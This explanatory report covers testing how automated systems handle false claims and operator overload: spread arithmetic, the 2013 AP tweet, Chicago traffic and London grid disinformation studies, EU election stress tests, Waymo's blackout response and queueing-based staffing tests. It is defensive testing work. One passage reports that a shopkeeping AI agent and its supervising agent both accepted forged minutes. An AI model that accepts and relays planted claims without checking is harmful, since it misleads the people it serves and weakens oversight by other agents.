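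For each step, the log should record who passed the claim to whom, when, and in what words. After 20 minutes the testers issue a correction through the original source and keep recording.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The false report arrives |
| 10:20 | The testers send the correction |
| 10:21 | The map marks Mill Lane as open |
| 10:34 | The last car returns to its normal route |
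| 11:15 | The chatbot stops mentioning a closure |
| 13:05 | The other company's map removes the closure |

The map recovers in one minute and the cars in 14, but the claim remains elsewhere for two and three-quarter hours. During that time, the other company's map may send the closure back, and the software may treat it as a new report and close the street again. Testers should therefore keep recording until the last copy is gone.

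Testers should also send false corrections, such as a message that a street still closed for roadworks has reopened. A system that accepts every correction at once will have excellent recovery times, but it will be easy to fool.

### When a claim keeps growing

Whether a claim dies out depends largely on its reproduction number, the average number of new people or programs that accept it from each one that already has. If each recipient who accepts the claim passes it to 4 others, and each of them accepts it with probability 0.2, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. One seed leads to 0.8 new acceptances on average, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The total is

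1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

So about five recipients accept the claim, including the first. Another 16 hear it and reject it.

| Chance of acceptance | Reproduction number | Average number who accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | Grows until new recipients run out |

Raising the chance of acceptance from 0.20 to 0.24 makes the total number of recipients who accept the claim five times as large. At 0.30, the claim can keep spreading. The company could control the spread again without making anyone more sceptical by limiting each recipient to passing the claim to 3 others instead of 4. The reproduction number would then be 0.9, and about ten recipients would accept the claim.

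A single run can easily mislead testers. Even with a reproduction number of 1.2, the claim dies out by itself about 60% of the time, because the first few recipients may all reject it. The probability *q* of dying out satisfies *q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴, since each of the four contacts either rejects the claim or starts a chain that dies out, and the solution below 1 is about 0.598. Testers need six runs for a 95% chance of seeing the claim take off at least once.

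The calculation assumes that every contact is new. In a small company, the same people soon hear the claim again, so it spreads more slowly than the formula predicts. The calculation also assumes that the claim travels from one recipient to the next. If all 40 cars take their road closures from one map, a claim only has to be added to that map to reach them all.

Most online posts do not spread far. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of a billion cases of online sharing, the vast majority of which ended with the first broadcast or one step after it. The rare posts that spread further matter more for automated systems, which can forward a claim to thousands of recipients in one step.

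### Three reports from one source

Software often treats agreement between sources as confirmation. That works only if the sources found out independently.

Suppose Mill Lane is closed on 10 days in 1,000. Each source reports a closure on 80% of the days when the street is closed and, by mistake, on 5% of the days when it is open. Over the 1,000 days, one source will give 8 true reports and about 50 false ones, so a single report is correct about 14% of the time.

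If three independent sources all report a closure, it is real 98% of the time, because they rarely make the same mistake on the same day. But if two of them copy the first, all three are wrong whenever the first is wrong, so the probability that the closure is real is still 14%, the same as with one report.

Even a 10% chance that all three reports come from one source lowers the probability that the street is closed from 98% to 52%, if the reports are otherwise independent. The drop is this large because three independent mistakes are so rare that most false agreements come from copying.

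To test for this, the team plants one report, lets two other feeds copy it and compares the system's response with its response to a single report. The two responses should be nearly the same. If the street closes only after the copies arrive, the software is counting messages instead of original sources. Testers should repeat the run with reworded copies, since a program that removes exact duplicates may still count these as separate reports.

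A picture from a passing car would be better evidence than another written report. But cars with the same software can all misread the same sign, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

### The false White House tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Fortune (2013) gives the time of the post as 1:07:50 pm. According to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013), the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly erasing $136.5 billion of its value. The news agency and the White House denied the report, as KQED recounts, and prices recovered. According to The TRADE's *Don’t make a hash of it!*, another index, the Dow Jones, recovered about four minutes after its 1% fall.

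People in the market blamed automated trading, according to Firstpost. According to Fortune, computers at many high-speed trading firms had probably processed the tweet but were unlikely to have started the fall. It was unclear whether the digital news feeds from Dow Jones and Reuters included tweets. Human traders may have sold first, with programs then reacting to the lower price.

A test can separate these reactions. The table shows how much of its holdings a trading program sells within a minute, using assumed figures.

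| | Prices steady | Prices fall by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No headline | 0% | 15% |
| False headline | 2% | 40% |

The program hardly reacts to the headline when prices are steady, so a team that tested only the headline would pass the program. But when the price is falling, the headline adds 25 percentage points to the program's sales.

To measure spread, the team can put ten programs in a simulated market and give the headline to only one. If the other nine also sell, the claim has affected them through the falling price. Replaying prices from April 2013 would not show this, because recorded prices don't respond to a program's orders.

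A quick market recovery doesn't repair every loss. A fund that held $10 million of shares before the 0.93% fall, sold them at the bottom and bought them back at the old price would have lost $93,000. Testers should therefore record losses as well as the time until prices return to normal. Trading halts can interrupt a fall, but they don't reverse sales already made.

### False traffic alerts in Chicago

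A false claim can also disrupt a physical system without anyone tampering with its equipment. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021) examines alerts that send drivers away from certain streets and advertisements that attract them to one place.

They first surveyed people online. Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89% rated their likelihood of taking another route at 6 or more out of 10, and 55% rated their likelihood of forwarding the message that high. In a separate group of 1,000 who saw a picture of a "road ahead closed" sign, 97% rated their likelihood of obeying it at 6 or more. For a message about a one-day sale at a shop, the figure was 50%. People were saying how they would respond to a message from an unfamiliar sender, and they may act differently on the way to work.

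The team then simulated a day's traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips on a network of nearly 80,000 junctions and road ends. The model divides each lane into cells 7.5 metres long and moves the cars forward every second, depending on how many cells ahead are empty. The false alerts covered ten targets, counting each direction of a street separately. Drivers who believed the alerts took the shortest route that avoided all ten.

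Finding the ten streets to target for the most disruption is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every such problem in a reasonable time as the network grows. Waniek and colleagues used a simpler rule that needs only a map of the city and repeatedly picks the street on the largest number of shortest paths not yet affected. An attacker could do the same, so the difficulty of finding the worst ten streets offers little protection. Testers who use such a rule may also underestimate the worst case, because it may not find those ten streets.

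When 25% of drivers followed the alerts, about 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer. At 75%, about 29,300 trips did, almost 27 times as many but still less than 0.6% of all trips.

At 50%, the alerts delayed 9.3% of drivers but shortened the trips of 7.3%, partly because closing a street can improve traffic flow, an effect known as Braess's paradox. With ten randomly chosen targets, the shares were 5.5% and 5.6%. A citywide average would hide most of these effects, so testers should count long delays separately.

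For the false sale, the team sent drivers to a shop in the city centre. If 10% of drivers whose route passed within a kilometre of the shop drove to it, it drew about 20,000 vehicles, plus 1,000 extra trips from elsewhere. Traffic around the shop became much heavier, but most trips that stayed more than a kilometre away lost almost no time.

The simulated trips lasted 22.6 minutes on average, close to the 23.2 minutes in a survey of American drivers. Waniek and colleagues take this as evidence that the model is realistic, but the evidence is weak because the survey covers the whole country and the model lets cars reach 84 miles per hour on any street. The simulated drivers also choose the shortest route rather than the fastest and do not change it when they meet a jam, so navigation apps might reduce the delays in practice.

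The false alerts lasted for 24 hours, so the study does not measure recovery. Waniek and colleagues suggest that navigation apps should let people near a supposed accident confirm or deny it. This could shorten the disruption, but drivers who believe the alert avoid the street and can't report that it is clear. A company whose 40 robotaxis all avoid Mill Lane has the same problem, but it could send one car to check.

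### False discounts in London

Raman and colleagues studied a false message offering half-price electricity from 8 pm to 10 pm. If enough households wait until then to charge their electric cars, the extra demand could overload the power lines.

The grid's layout is confidential, so the researchers built a model of Greater London's network by assuming that power lines follow the roads. Each line switches off if its peak demand rises more than 10% above normal, cutting power to every line beyond it. They also assumed that the grid had been upgraded to cope with normal charging for the number of electric cars in the model.

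The team surveyed 5,124 people to estimate how many would respond to the message. Some saw it as coming from a friend and others from a stranger, and some versions required clicking on a link. People tend to exaggerate in surveys, so the researchers converted the answers to probabilities in three ways, with an answer of 5 out of 10 becoming 50%, 25% or 12.5%. They then simulated social networks of a million people in which recipients could forward the message to one, two or three friends. Forwarding stopped after one step.

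Suppose 15% of households have electric cars and the attacker sends the message to 30% of the population. Depending on the assumptions, between 9.4% and 26.8% of people change their electricity use, and between 5.6% and 100% of residents lose power. This range is too wide for a forecast. It mainly shows how much the result depends on how closely people's actions match their survey answers.

The lines' spare capacity matters at least as much. With electric cars in 20% of households and 17% of people responding to the message, 35.4% of consumers lost power when lines could carry 10% more than their normal peak. That figure fell to 5.9% with 15% spare capacity and to 1.4% with 20%. A power company could therefore reduce the harm without persuading anyone to distrust the message, although Raman and colleagues point out that upgrading lines is expensive.

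The model includes only homes and assumes the power company doesn't react. It also excludes homes with automatic energy management, which adjusts appliances to price signals from the company. A false text message would not affect these homes, but a false price in the signal itself could make every car charger with the same rule start at once. A test with automatic chargers should therefore include a response rate near 100%, well above the range in the survey-based simulations.

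### Claims passed between AI agents

AI agents can pass false claims to each other in ordinary language. In the newsroom trial, both Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and the agent supervising it accepted the forged minutes. A second agent may therefore fail to stop a false claim, though one incident doesn't show how often that happens.

The robotaxi company could measure this with three agents. One summarises messages from residents, another turns the summaries into notices, and a third answers passengers. The false report contains no instruction, so it is not prompt injection, and a filter that looks for planted commands would let it through.

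If each agent keeps the words "one resident reports" 70% of the time, the words remain after three agents in 0.7³, or 34%, of cases. In the other two-thirds, the passenger reads that Mill Lane is closed, with no sign that this came from one person. The company could store the source in a separate data field that every agent must pass on, then run the test again.

The agents may also save the claim in shared notes. If the third agent receives the correction but the notes aren't updated, another agent can read the claim there the next day and reintroduce it. The recovery test should therefore include a fresh conversation after the correction. The team should also repeat the test with agents based on different models, in case a shared blind spot explains the result.

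Testers of a chatbot that answers the public should vary the question as well. They can ask neutrally whether Mill Lane is open, ask a leading question about when it will reopen, or request a notice to passengers about the closure. If the chatbot can search the web, they should also plant the claim on a page in a closed copy of the search results, since a chatbot that answers correctly without search may answer wrongly with it.

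Refusals complicate the comparison between chatbots. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions and repeats the false claim in 10 answers, while another declines 60 questions and repeats the claim in 5 answers. The second repeats the claim fewer times but in a larger share of its answers, 12.5% compared with 10%. Testers should report both the number of refusals and the share of answers that are false.

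### What simulated populations leave out

Simulated friends are often less alike than real friends, who tend to share interests and opinions. Raman and colleagues, for example, gave each simulated person the answers of a randomly chosen survey participant, so friends were no more alike than strangers.

Who talks to whom can change whether a claim spreads. Suppose half the population accepts a claim with probability 0.35 and the other half with probability 0.05, and everyone who accepts it tells 4 others. If people mix at random, the average probability is 0.2, so each person who accepts the claim convinces 0.8 others on average (the reproduction number), and the claim dies out. If each half talks only among itself, the reproduction number in the more trusting half is 1.4, so the claim can spread there even though the average probability across the population is still 0.2.

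Simulations also tend to leave out people who contradict the claim. In the London model, nobody warns anyone else. Raman and colleagues justify this by noting that customers would discover the trick only when the monthly bill arrived. The same assumption would be unrealistic for a street closure, because anyone standing in Mill Lane can see that the street is open. On the other hand, a limit of three friends may be too low, since one public post can reach hundreds of people.

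Testers can use language models to play the recipients and collect written replies as well as yes-or-no answers. But copies of one model may accept or reject a claim almost unanimously where a real population would be divided, even if each copy is given its own name, age and job. Before relying on these simulated recipients, the team should compare their answers with those of real people who read the same messages.

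A live experiment would be more realistic, but Waniek and colleagues point out the ethical and safety problems of sending false alerts to large numbers of unwitting drivers. A small group of volunteers could agree to receive some false messages without knowing which ones. They would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the team should treat their acceptance rate as a low estimate.

### Election stress tests of online platforms

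The European Union has organised exercises on false information with the companies whose platforms spread it. The exercises are connected to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections.

The first stress test took place on 24 April 2024, before that year's European elections. According to the European Commission's *Commission stress tests platforms’ election readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the participants were large platforms, national regulators and civil society organisations. Kroet (2024) reported that Meta, TikTok and X were among the companies invited and that taking part was voluntary.

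The Commission based its fictitious scenarios on past attempts to manipulate elections. They included:

- fake audio and video made with artificial intelligence
- groups of accounts secretly working together
- threats and harassment to silence people
- false information about how to vote
- incitement to violence based on manipulated information
- cyberattacks that support a disinformation campaign

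Germany held a similar exercise on 31 January 2025, shortly before its federal election. The European Commission's *German Digital Services Coordinator tests platforms’ readiness under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X as participants. The president of the German regulator said it was well prepared (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). Romania's regulator ran another before the country's election in May 2025, with TikTok, Google, Meta and X among the participants (MLex, *Major online platforms participated in stress test before Romanian election*, 2025).

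The public learned little about the results. The Commission announced that participants in the 2024 exercise found gaps, but did not say what they were. The announcement of the German exercise includes neither scenario details nor results. The European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), a guide for national regulators, restricts its specific examples, case studies and methods to internal use. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weaknesses would help people exploit them. The European Commission's *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), a web page last updated in September 2026, announces a second edition of the guide that takes recent elections into account.

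The guide describes a stress test as a tabletop exercise, lasting from two hours to a day, in which participants discuss a scenario and work out who would do what. Such an exercise can reveal that a regulator has the wrong telephone number for a platform, but it can't measure how many people would see a false video before moderators removed it.

Evidence from elections is also hard to interpret. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) examined 1.58 billion moderation actions that eight large platforms reported over eight months around the European elections. It found no significant change in how the platforms enforced their rules, so either they did not adapt or the structure of the database hid the changes. In *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, Quaritsch looks at later elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, where platforms claimed that their measures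 were effective while outside observers often reported failures. She argues that the public data are too incomplete to show which account is right, and that neither the law nor the Commission's guidelines offer practical benchmarks for an adequate response.

The organisers could set such a benchmark for the exercise itself. For example, they could plant a false voting date in a closed copy of a platform, double the number of posts repeating it at each step, and require moderators to label or remove 95% of them within an hour. The platform could then publish the step at which it missed this target and how long it took to recover, without revealing how its detection works.

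## Testing what happens when human operators are overloaded

If false posts double at every step, moderators eventually fall behind. The people who answer robotaxis' requests for help can be overloaded in the same way. A whole fleet may need help at once for the same reason, as Waymo's did in San Francisco during the blackout of 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

According to Fortune, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote-assistance agent before going and wait at the junction for the answer.

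Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an agent to respond, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

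The times below show how this affected the city's emergency services. All except the time of Waymo's suspension of service come from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
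| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline and ask the company to move that car |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and robotaxi companies receive a message to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking Grant Avenue, near the fire |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
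| 5:55 pm | City staff call again about the ambulance, and Waymo suspends its service at about the same time |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785.

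Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he texted Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 pm about a car blocking a fire engine. At 8:24 pm she wrote that all the locations had been clear since before 7 pm and apologized that nobody had told him. A company cannot count on the mayor to rank the requests it receives by urgency.

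The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late. Most reports came between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, so suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. SFMTA believes staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work. It also admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

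Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who helped develop ASTAA, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. By Waymo's account, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

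### What the stops can and cannot measure

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 829 of its cars were there at some point during those hours. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 retrievals in its account of a March 2026 city hearing.

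The same account also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. It is almost twice the number of cars that entered the area, because one car could stop several times.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the 1,593 stops by 7,000 gives 23%, but this isn't a failure rate, because many of the stops may have had nothing to do with a dark signal. The count includes cars held up by traffic jams or other drivers. It also leaves out cars that waited at a dark signal for less than two minutes.

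The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that blocks a street for half an hour and then drives away counts as a success. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, complains that Waymo did not disclose how many confirmation requests it received, how long the answers took or how many cars stalled at junctions while waiting for them. The complaint is still fair, because anyone trying to work out how overloaded the agents were would need those numbers.

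A stranded car also does not prove that an operator was overloaded. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes cars that could not get through flooded streets during a storm in November 2026. More agents might not have helped those cars.

### Why the wait grows so quickly

Suppose a fleet has *N* vehicles and *c* operators. Each vehicle drives for *T* minutes, sends a request, waits *W* minutes for a free operator and then gets an answer after another *s* minutes. The whole cycle takes *T* + *W* + *s* minutes, so the fleet sends *N* / (*T* + *W* + *s*) requests per minute. The operators can answer at most *c* / *s* per minute. Once all of them are busy all the time, the two rates are equal, and

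*W* ≈ *Ns*/*c* − *T* − *s*.

If the result is negative, the operators have time to spare and the wait is short.

If 70 operators serve 829 vehicles and each vehicle goes five minutes between requests, the wait is about 0.4 minutes when an answer takes 30 seconds. Doubling the time per answer to one minute makes the wait about fourteen times as long, or about 5.8 minutes.

Each operator serves nearly 12 vehicles, so a vehicle in the queue has to wait while the operator answers all the others. Every extra second per answer adds almost 11 seconds to the wait. With these numbers, operators become saturated when an answer takes about 28 seconds. A team that measured 25 seconds on a quiet afternoon could easily conclude that it had enough staff.

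| Operators | Wait with 30-second answers | Wait with one-minute answers |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| 70 | 0.4 min | 5.8 min |
| 35 | 6.3 min | 17.7 min |
| 25 | 11.1 min | 27.2 min |

This is not a reconstruction of the blackout, because only two of the numbers are based on published figures and neither fits exactly. The 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time, and the 70 agents served Waymo's worldwide fleet in February 2026. The number on duty that December evening is not public. The five minutes between requests and the time per answer are assumptions.

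When operators are overloaded, the queue of waiting vehicles eventually levels off, because the fleet is finite and a vehicle that is already waiting sends no new requests. By then, much of the fleet may be standing still. With one-minute answers, about 409 of the 829 vehicles would be waiting at any moment, and another 70 would be getting an answer. An ordinary call-centre formula instead predicts a queue that grows without limit, because it assumes an endless supply of new callers.

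Stopped vehicles can worsen the overload by blocking others, which then send help requests too. If the time between requests falls from five minutes to three, the wait rises from 5.8 to 7.8 minutes.

### When everyone asks at once

The formula describes a steady surge, but requests can also arrive in a batch. If 200 vehicles ask for help in the same second, and 70 operators take 30 seconds each, the last vehicles wait a minute. If the same 200 requests came evenly over ten minutes, nobody would wait. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) develop a method for staffing a support centre when requests arrive in large batches. Their batches come mainly from a system in which one car sends many hypothetical versions of the road ahead to several people at once. They conclude that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. That is probably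 true on most days, but sharing operators saves staff only when cars need help at different times, and in a blackout they need it at the same time.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes an extreme example in which automated systems do all the driving in the United States. It uses a staffing estimate, based on queueing theory, of 19,072 remote drivers. If an emergency left every vehicle on the road in need of a remote driver, they would receive 147,000 requests, almost eight each.

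The same problem can arise with an efficient plan for a small fleet. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates a trucking company that replaces 250 drivers with 125 remote ones, who use the gaps between trips to drive other trucks. It suggests choosing the smallest staff that meets a target, such as an average time in the queue. That staff would be enough on ordinary days, but the company could meet its average for the year and still have an evening when no requests were answered.

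### Who answers, and how fast the connection is

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The agents wait in a common pool and answer one request at a time, rather than each watching 43 cars. An agent's next request may come from another city. The median one-way connection delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

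Waymo gave Senator Edward Markey more details in a letter, which his office published with *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) and letters from five other companies. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, while a team based only in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

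Suppose cars normally withdraw 80% of their requests within a few seconds, so agents have to answer only one in five. If a blackout makes the cars wait for an answer every time, the agents have five times as much work from the same number of requests. Testers who simply double the agents' normal workload could miss this change.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares connection delays. Typical one-way delays range from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds. The office argues that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation, though it acknowledges that no research has found a limit on delay for remote assistance, as opposed to remote driving.

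During a surge, the queue matters far more than a delay of 250 milliseconds, because a wait of 5.8 minutes is about 1,400 times as long. A pedestrian walks about 30 centimetres in 250 milliseconds, but everyone who was at the junction may have left after 5.8 minutes. Testers should therefore check whether the agent sees a live picture or one that the car took when it sent the request.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their operators intervene. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate *T* or estimate when a fleet would saturate. Waymo also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio of agents to cars, according to SFCTA.

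Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup operators for catastrophic failures. According to the formula, the company in the example would need at least 139 operators to avoid saturation if each answer took one minute. That is about twice as many as it has, and the extra operators would have nothing to do on most days. The company could also reduce the number of cars on the road, as Zoox says it will when its operators are overloaded.

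### How many vehicles one person can help

Setting *c* to 1 in the formula gives the largest number of vehicles that one operator can serve before a permanent queue forms:

(*T* + *s*) / *s*.

Researchers who study teams of people and robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one operator can handle. If each robot goes five minutes between requests, fan-out is 11 when the operator takes 30 seconds to answer and 6 when the operator takes one minute. Fan-out falls from 11 to 7 if the operator also needs 15 seconds to make sense of each new street before spending 30 seconds on the answer.

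The calculation assumes that a person takes the same time for every answer. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested what people actually do by asking 23 participants to guide simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through.

Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed points that the program joined up, or chose from paths that the program suggested. Everyone tried all three methods with each number of cars, which came to 30 requests per person. They could deal with several cars at once, but their performance got worse. The software could send up to seven requests at a time, but the researchers stopped at four because earlier trials had shown that four was highly demanding.

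Participants resolved the fewest requests when they drew the path, possibly because drawing took more inputs. Without zooming out, a participant had to draw at least ten paths for each car, but could get the same car through by choosing from the suggested paths three times. With four cars and 120 seconds, that leaves three seconds for each drawing or ten seconds for each choice. Participants preferred choosing and rated it the most usable method, although they were less satisfied with it. A company might therefore be able to raise its failure threshold by changing the interface instead of hiring more operators.

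Professional agents may do better than these participants, but the conditions were also easier than real ones. The connection had no delay, and each trial lasted two minutes at most, too short for anyone to tire. By contrast, Interiano writes that Aurora's specialists, who help driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

Operators also need situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle and what is likely to happen next. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment from the HAVOC project in which 15 people monitored 10 automated trucks and had to help in five events, taking over with a steering wheel and pedals in two of them. Participants complained that they lacked information, including a view all around the truck, and did not know when the truck could take over again. An agent who joins from a pool probably has a harder start, because she hasn't seen what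 happened in the minutes before the request.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, studied people who monitored ground vehicles and aircraft in hazardous situations. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They measured situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which people rate their own understanding and the demands on their attention. Signals people could feel, alone or combined with visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual signals alone and did not increase workload.

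That is encouraging for designers, but both questionnaires rely on people's own judgement. Someone who never noticed a fire hose may sincerely report that she understood the scene. Wang and colleagues also found that workload was linked to situational demand in every condition, which is not very surprising when the same people answer similar questions about both. For a more direct check, testers can freeze the screen at a random moment and ask the agent which way the traffic is moving or whether anyone is standing in front of the car.

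### A wrong answer and a school bus

An agent can also answer promptly but make the situation more dangerous. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes such a case in Austin, Texas.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. State law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed. Four other drivers had already gone past, and there were no crashes.

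The car had done the right thing until it received the answer. During the blackout, a car that waited for an agent was in the way, but in Austin it would have been safer to keep waiting. The Austin exchange would pass a test that measured only response times, since the agent answered and the car moved on.

The investigators have not yet determined the cause. They do not say how long the answer took or whether the agent was busy, so the case does not prove that overload causes wrong answers. Senator Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered old pictures. The agent was in Michigan, which rules out the longer connection delay to the Philippines as the cause.

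The office also uses the case to question the companies' claim that their cars reject dangerous advice. The claim may be sounder for advice about where to drive than for advice about what something is. A car's sensors can detect a parked lorry in a path that an agent suggests, but if the agent wrongly says that a school bus has no active signals, the car may detect a clear road ahead and fail to reject the advice. Zoox's test of bad guidance altered paths and stopping points, so it did not cover this kind of mistake. Testers should include false answers to questions about what something is.

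Suppose agents in the example fleet can hurry. The error rates below are assumptions, and the rest comes from the formula.

| | Agents hurry | Agents take their time |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 30 s | 60 s |
| Wait for a free agent | 0.4 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of wrong answers | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong answers per minute, whole fleet | 4.2 | 0.7 |

When the agents hurry, the queue almost disappears, but they give six times as many wrong answers per minute because they answer twice as many requests with three times the error rate. Whether this is acceptable depends on the questions, since a wrong "no" about a school bus could lead to a child's death, while an unnecessary "no" at a dark signal causes a short delay.

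Time pressure may also lead agents to approve requests almost automatically. If 98 of every 100 requests should be approved, an agent who always clicks "yes" is right 98% of the time and very fast. According to its letter to the senator, Waymo measures agents by correctness and handling time, and this agent would score very well on both. The company also reviews samples of its agents' work and immediately withdraws the certification of those who make mistakes. That should discourage careless approval, but only if the samples include enough requests that the agent should have refused. Participants in the ROADS experiment received no such requests, because every car needed a way through the road works.

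### Setting up an overload test

In this invented example, a company has 200 robotaxis and ten human agents. On an ordinary evening, each car sends a request every 20 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The team makes simulated requests from recordings of real streets, as companies already do for training, and sends them to the agents' usual screens. Other staff look after the real cars during the test.

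Before the first run, the team sets three limits. Agents must answer 95% of routine requests within a minute and every urgent one within 15 seconds. They may wrongly approve at most 2% of the requests they should refuse.

The team then makes four things worse: the size of the surge, the network, the number of staff and the mix of urgent and routine requests. It starts by using the formula to predict the wait for the first three. In the table, the slow network adds 15 seconds to each answer.

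| Time between requests from each car | Ten agents, good network | Slow network | Three agents absent | Slow network and three absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 min |
| 10 min | 0 | 4.3 min | 3.8 min | 10.7 min |
| 5 min | 4.5 min | 9.3 min | 8.8 min | 15.7 min |
| 2 min | 7.5 min | 12.3 min | 11.8 min | 18.7 min |

The company can cope with a slow network or with three absent agents on an ordinary evening, but not with both.

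The zeros are optimistic because real requests do not arrive evenly. In the ten-minute row, ten agents with a good network are busy 95% of the time, so some cars would have to wait whenever a few requests came close together. The main reason to run the test with people, however, is to find out whether they still take 30 seconds per answer when 60 cars are waiting. They may speed up and make mistakes, or tire and slow down. The team should measure the time per answer at each step and use it to update the formula.

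#### Surge size and a broken connection

The team increases the request rate in steps, from one every 20 minutes to one every ten, five and two, and holds each rate long enough for the queue to settle. It should then return to the ordinary rate and keep recording until the queue is empty.

The test should also cut the connection completely. Several companies told the senator that their cars look for a safe place to stop when they lose the connection, which protects each car but may leave the agents with a backlog. If each car sends a request every ten minutes on average and the connection fails for five minutes, about 85 cars need an answer when it returns. The agents would take about 20 minutes to clear the queue, because new requests take up most of their time.

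#### Absent staff

Agents may be missing because of illness, a shift change or the emergency itself. The team can test this by removing two agents, then three, then five. It can choose them at random, since a manager may keep the best ones at their desks. It should also run the test at different times in the shift to see whether error rates rise towards the end.

One of the absent people should be the manager who can suspend the service. The team then measures how long the others take to find someone else with that authority and reach a decision. If ten agents together answer 20 requests a minute, they give another 200 answers under pressure for every ten minutes the others hesitate.

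#### Mixed urgency

Most of the simulated requests should be routine, such as confirming that a signal is dark. A few should come from cars that are blocking an ambulance or carrying a passenger in danger. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, an urgent request might wait 4.5 minutes, as long as a routine one. If it goes to the front of the queue, it waits about three seconds, because one of the ten agents becomes free that often.

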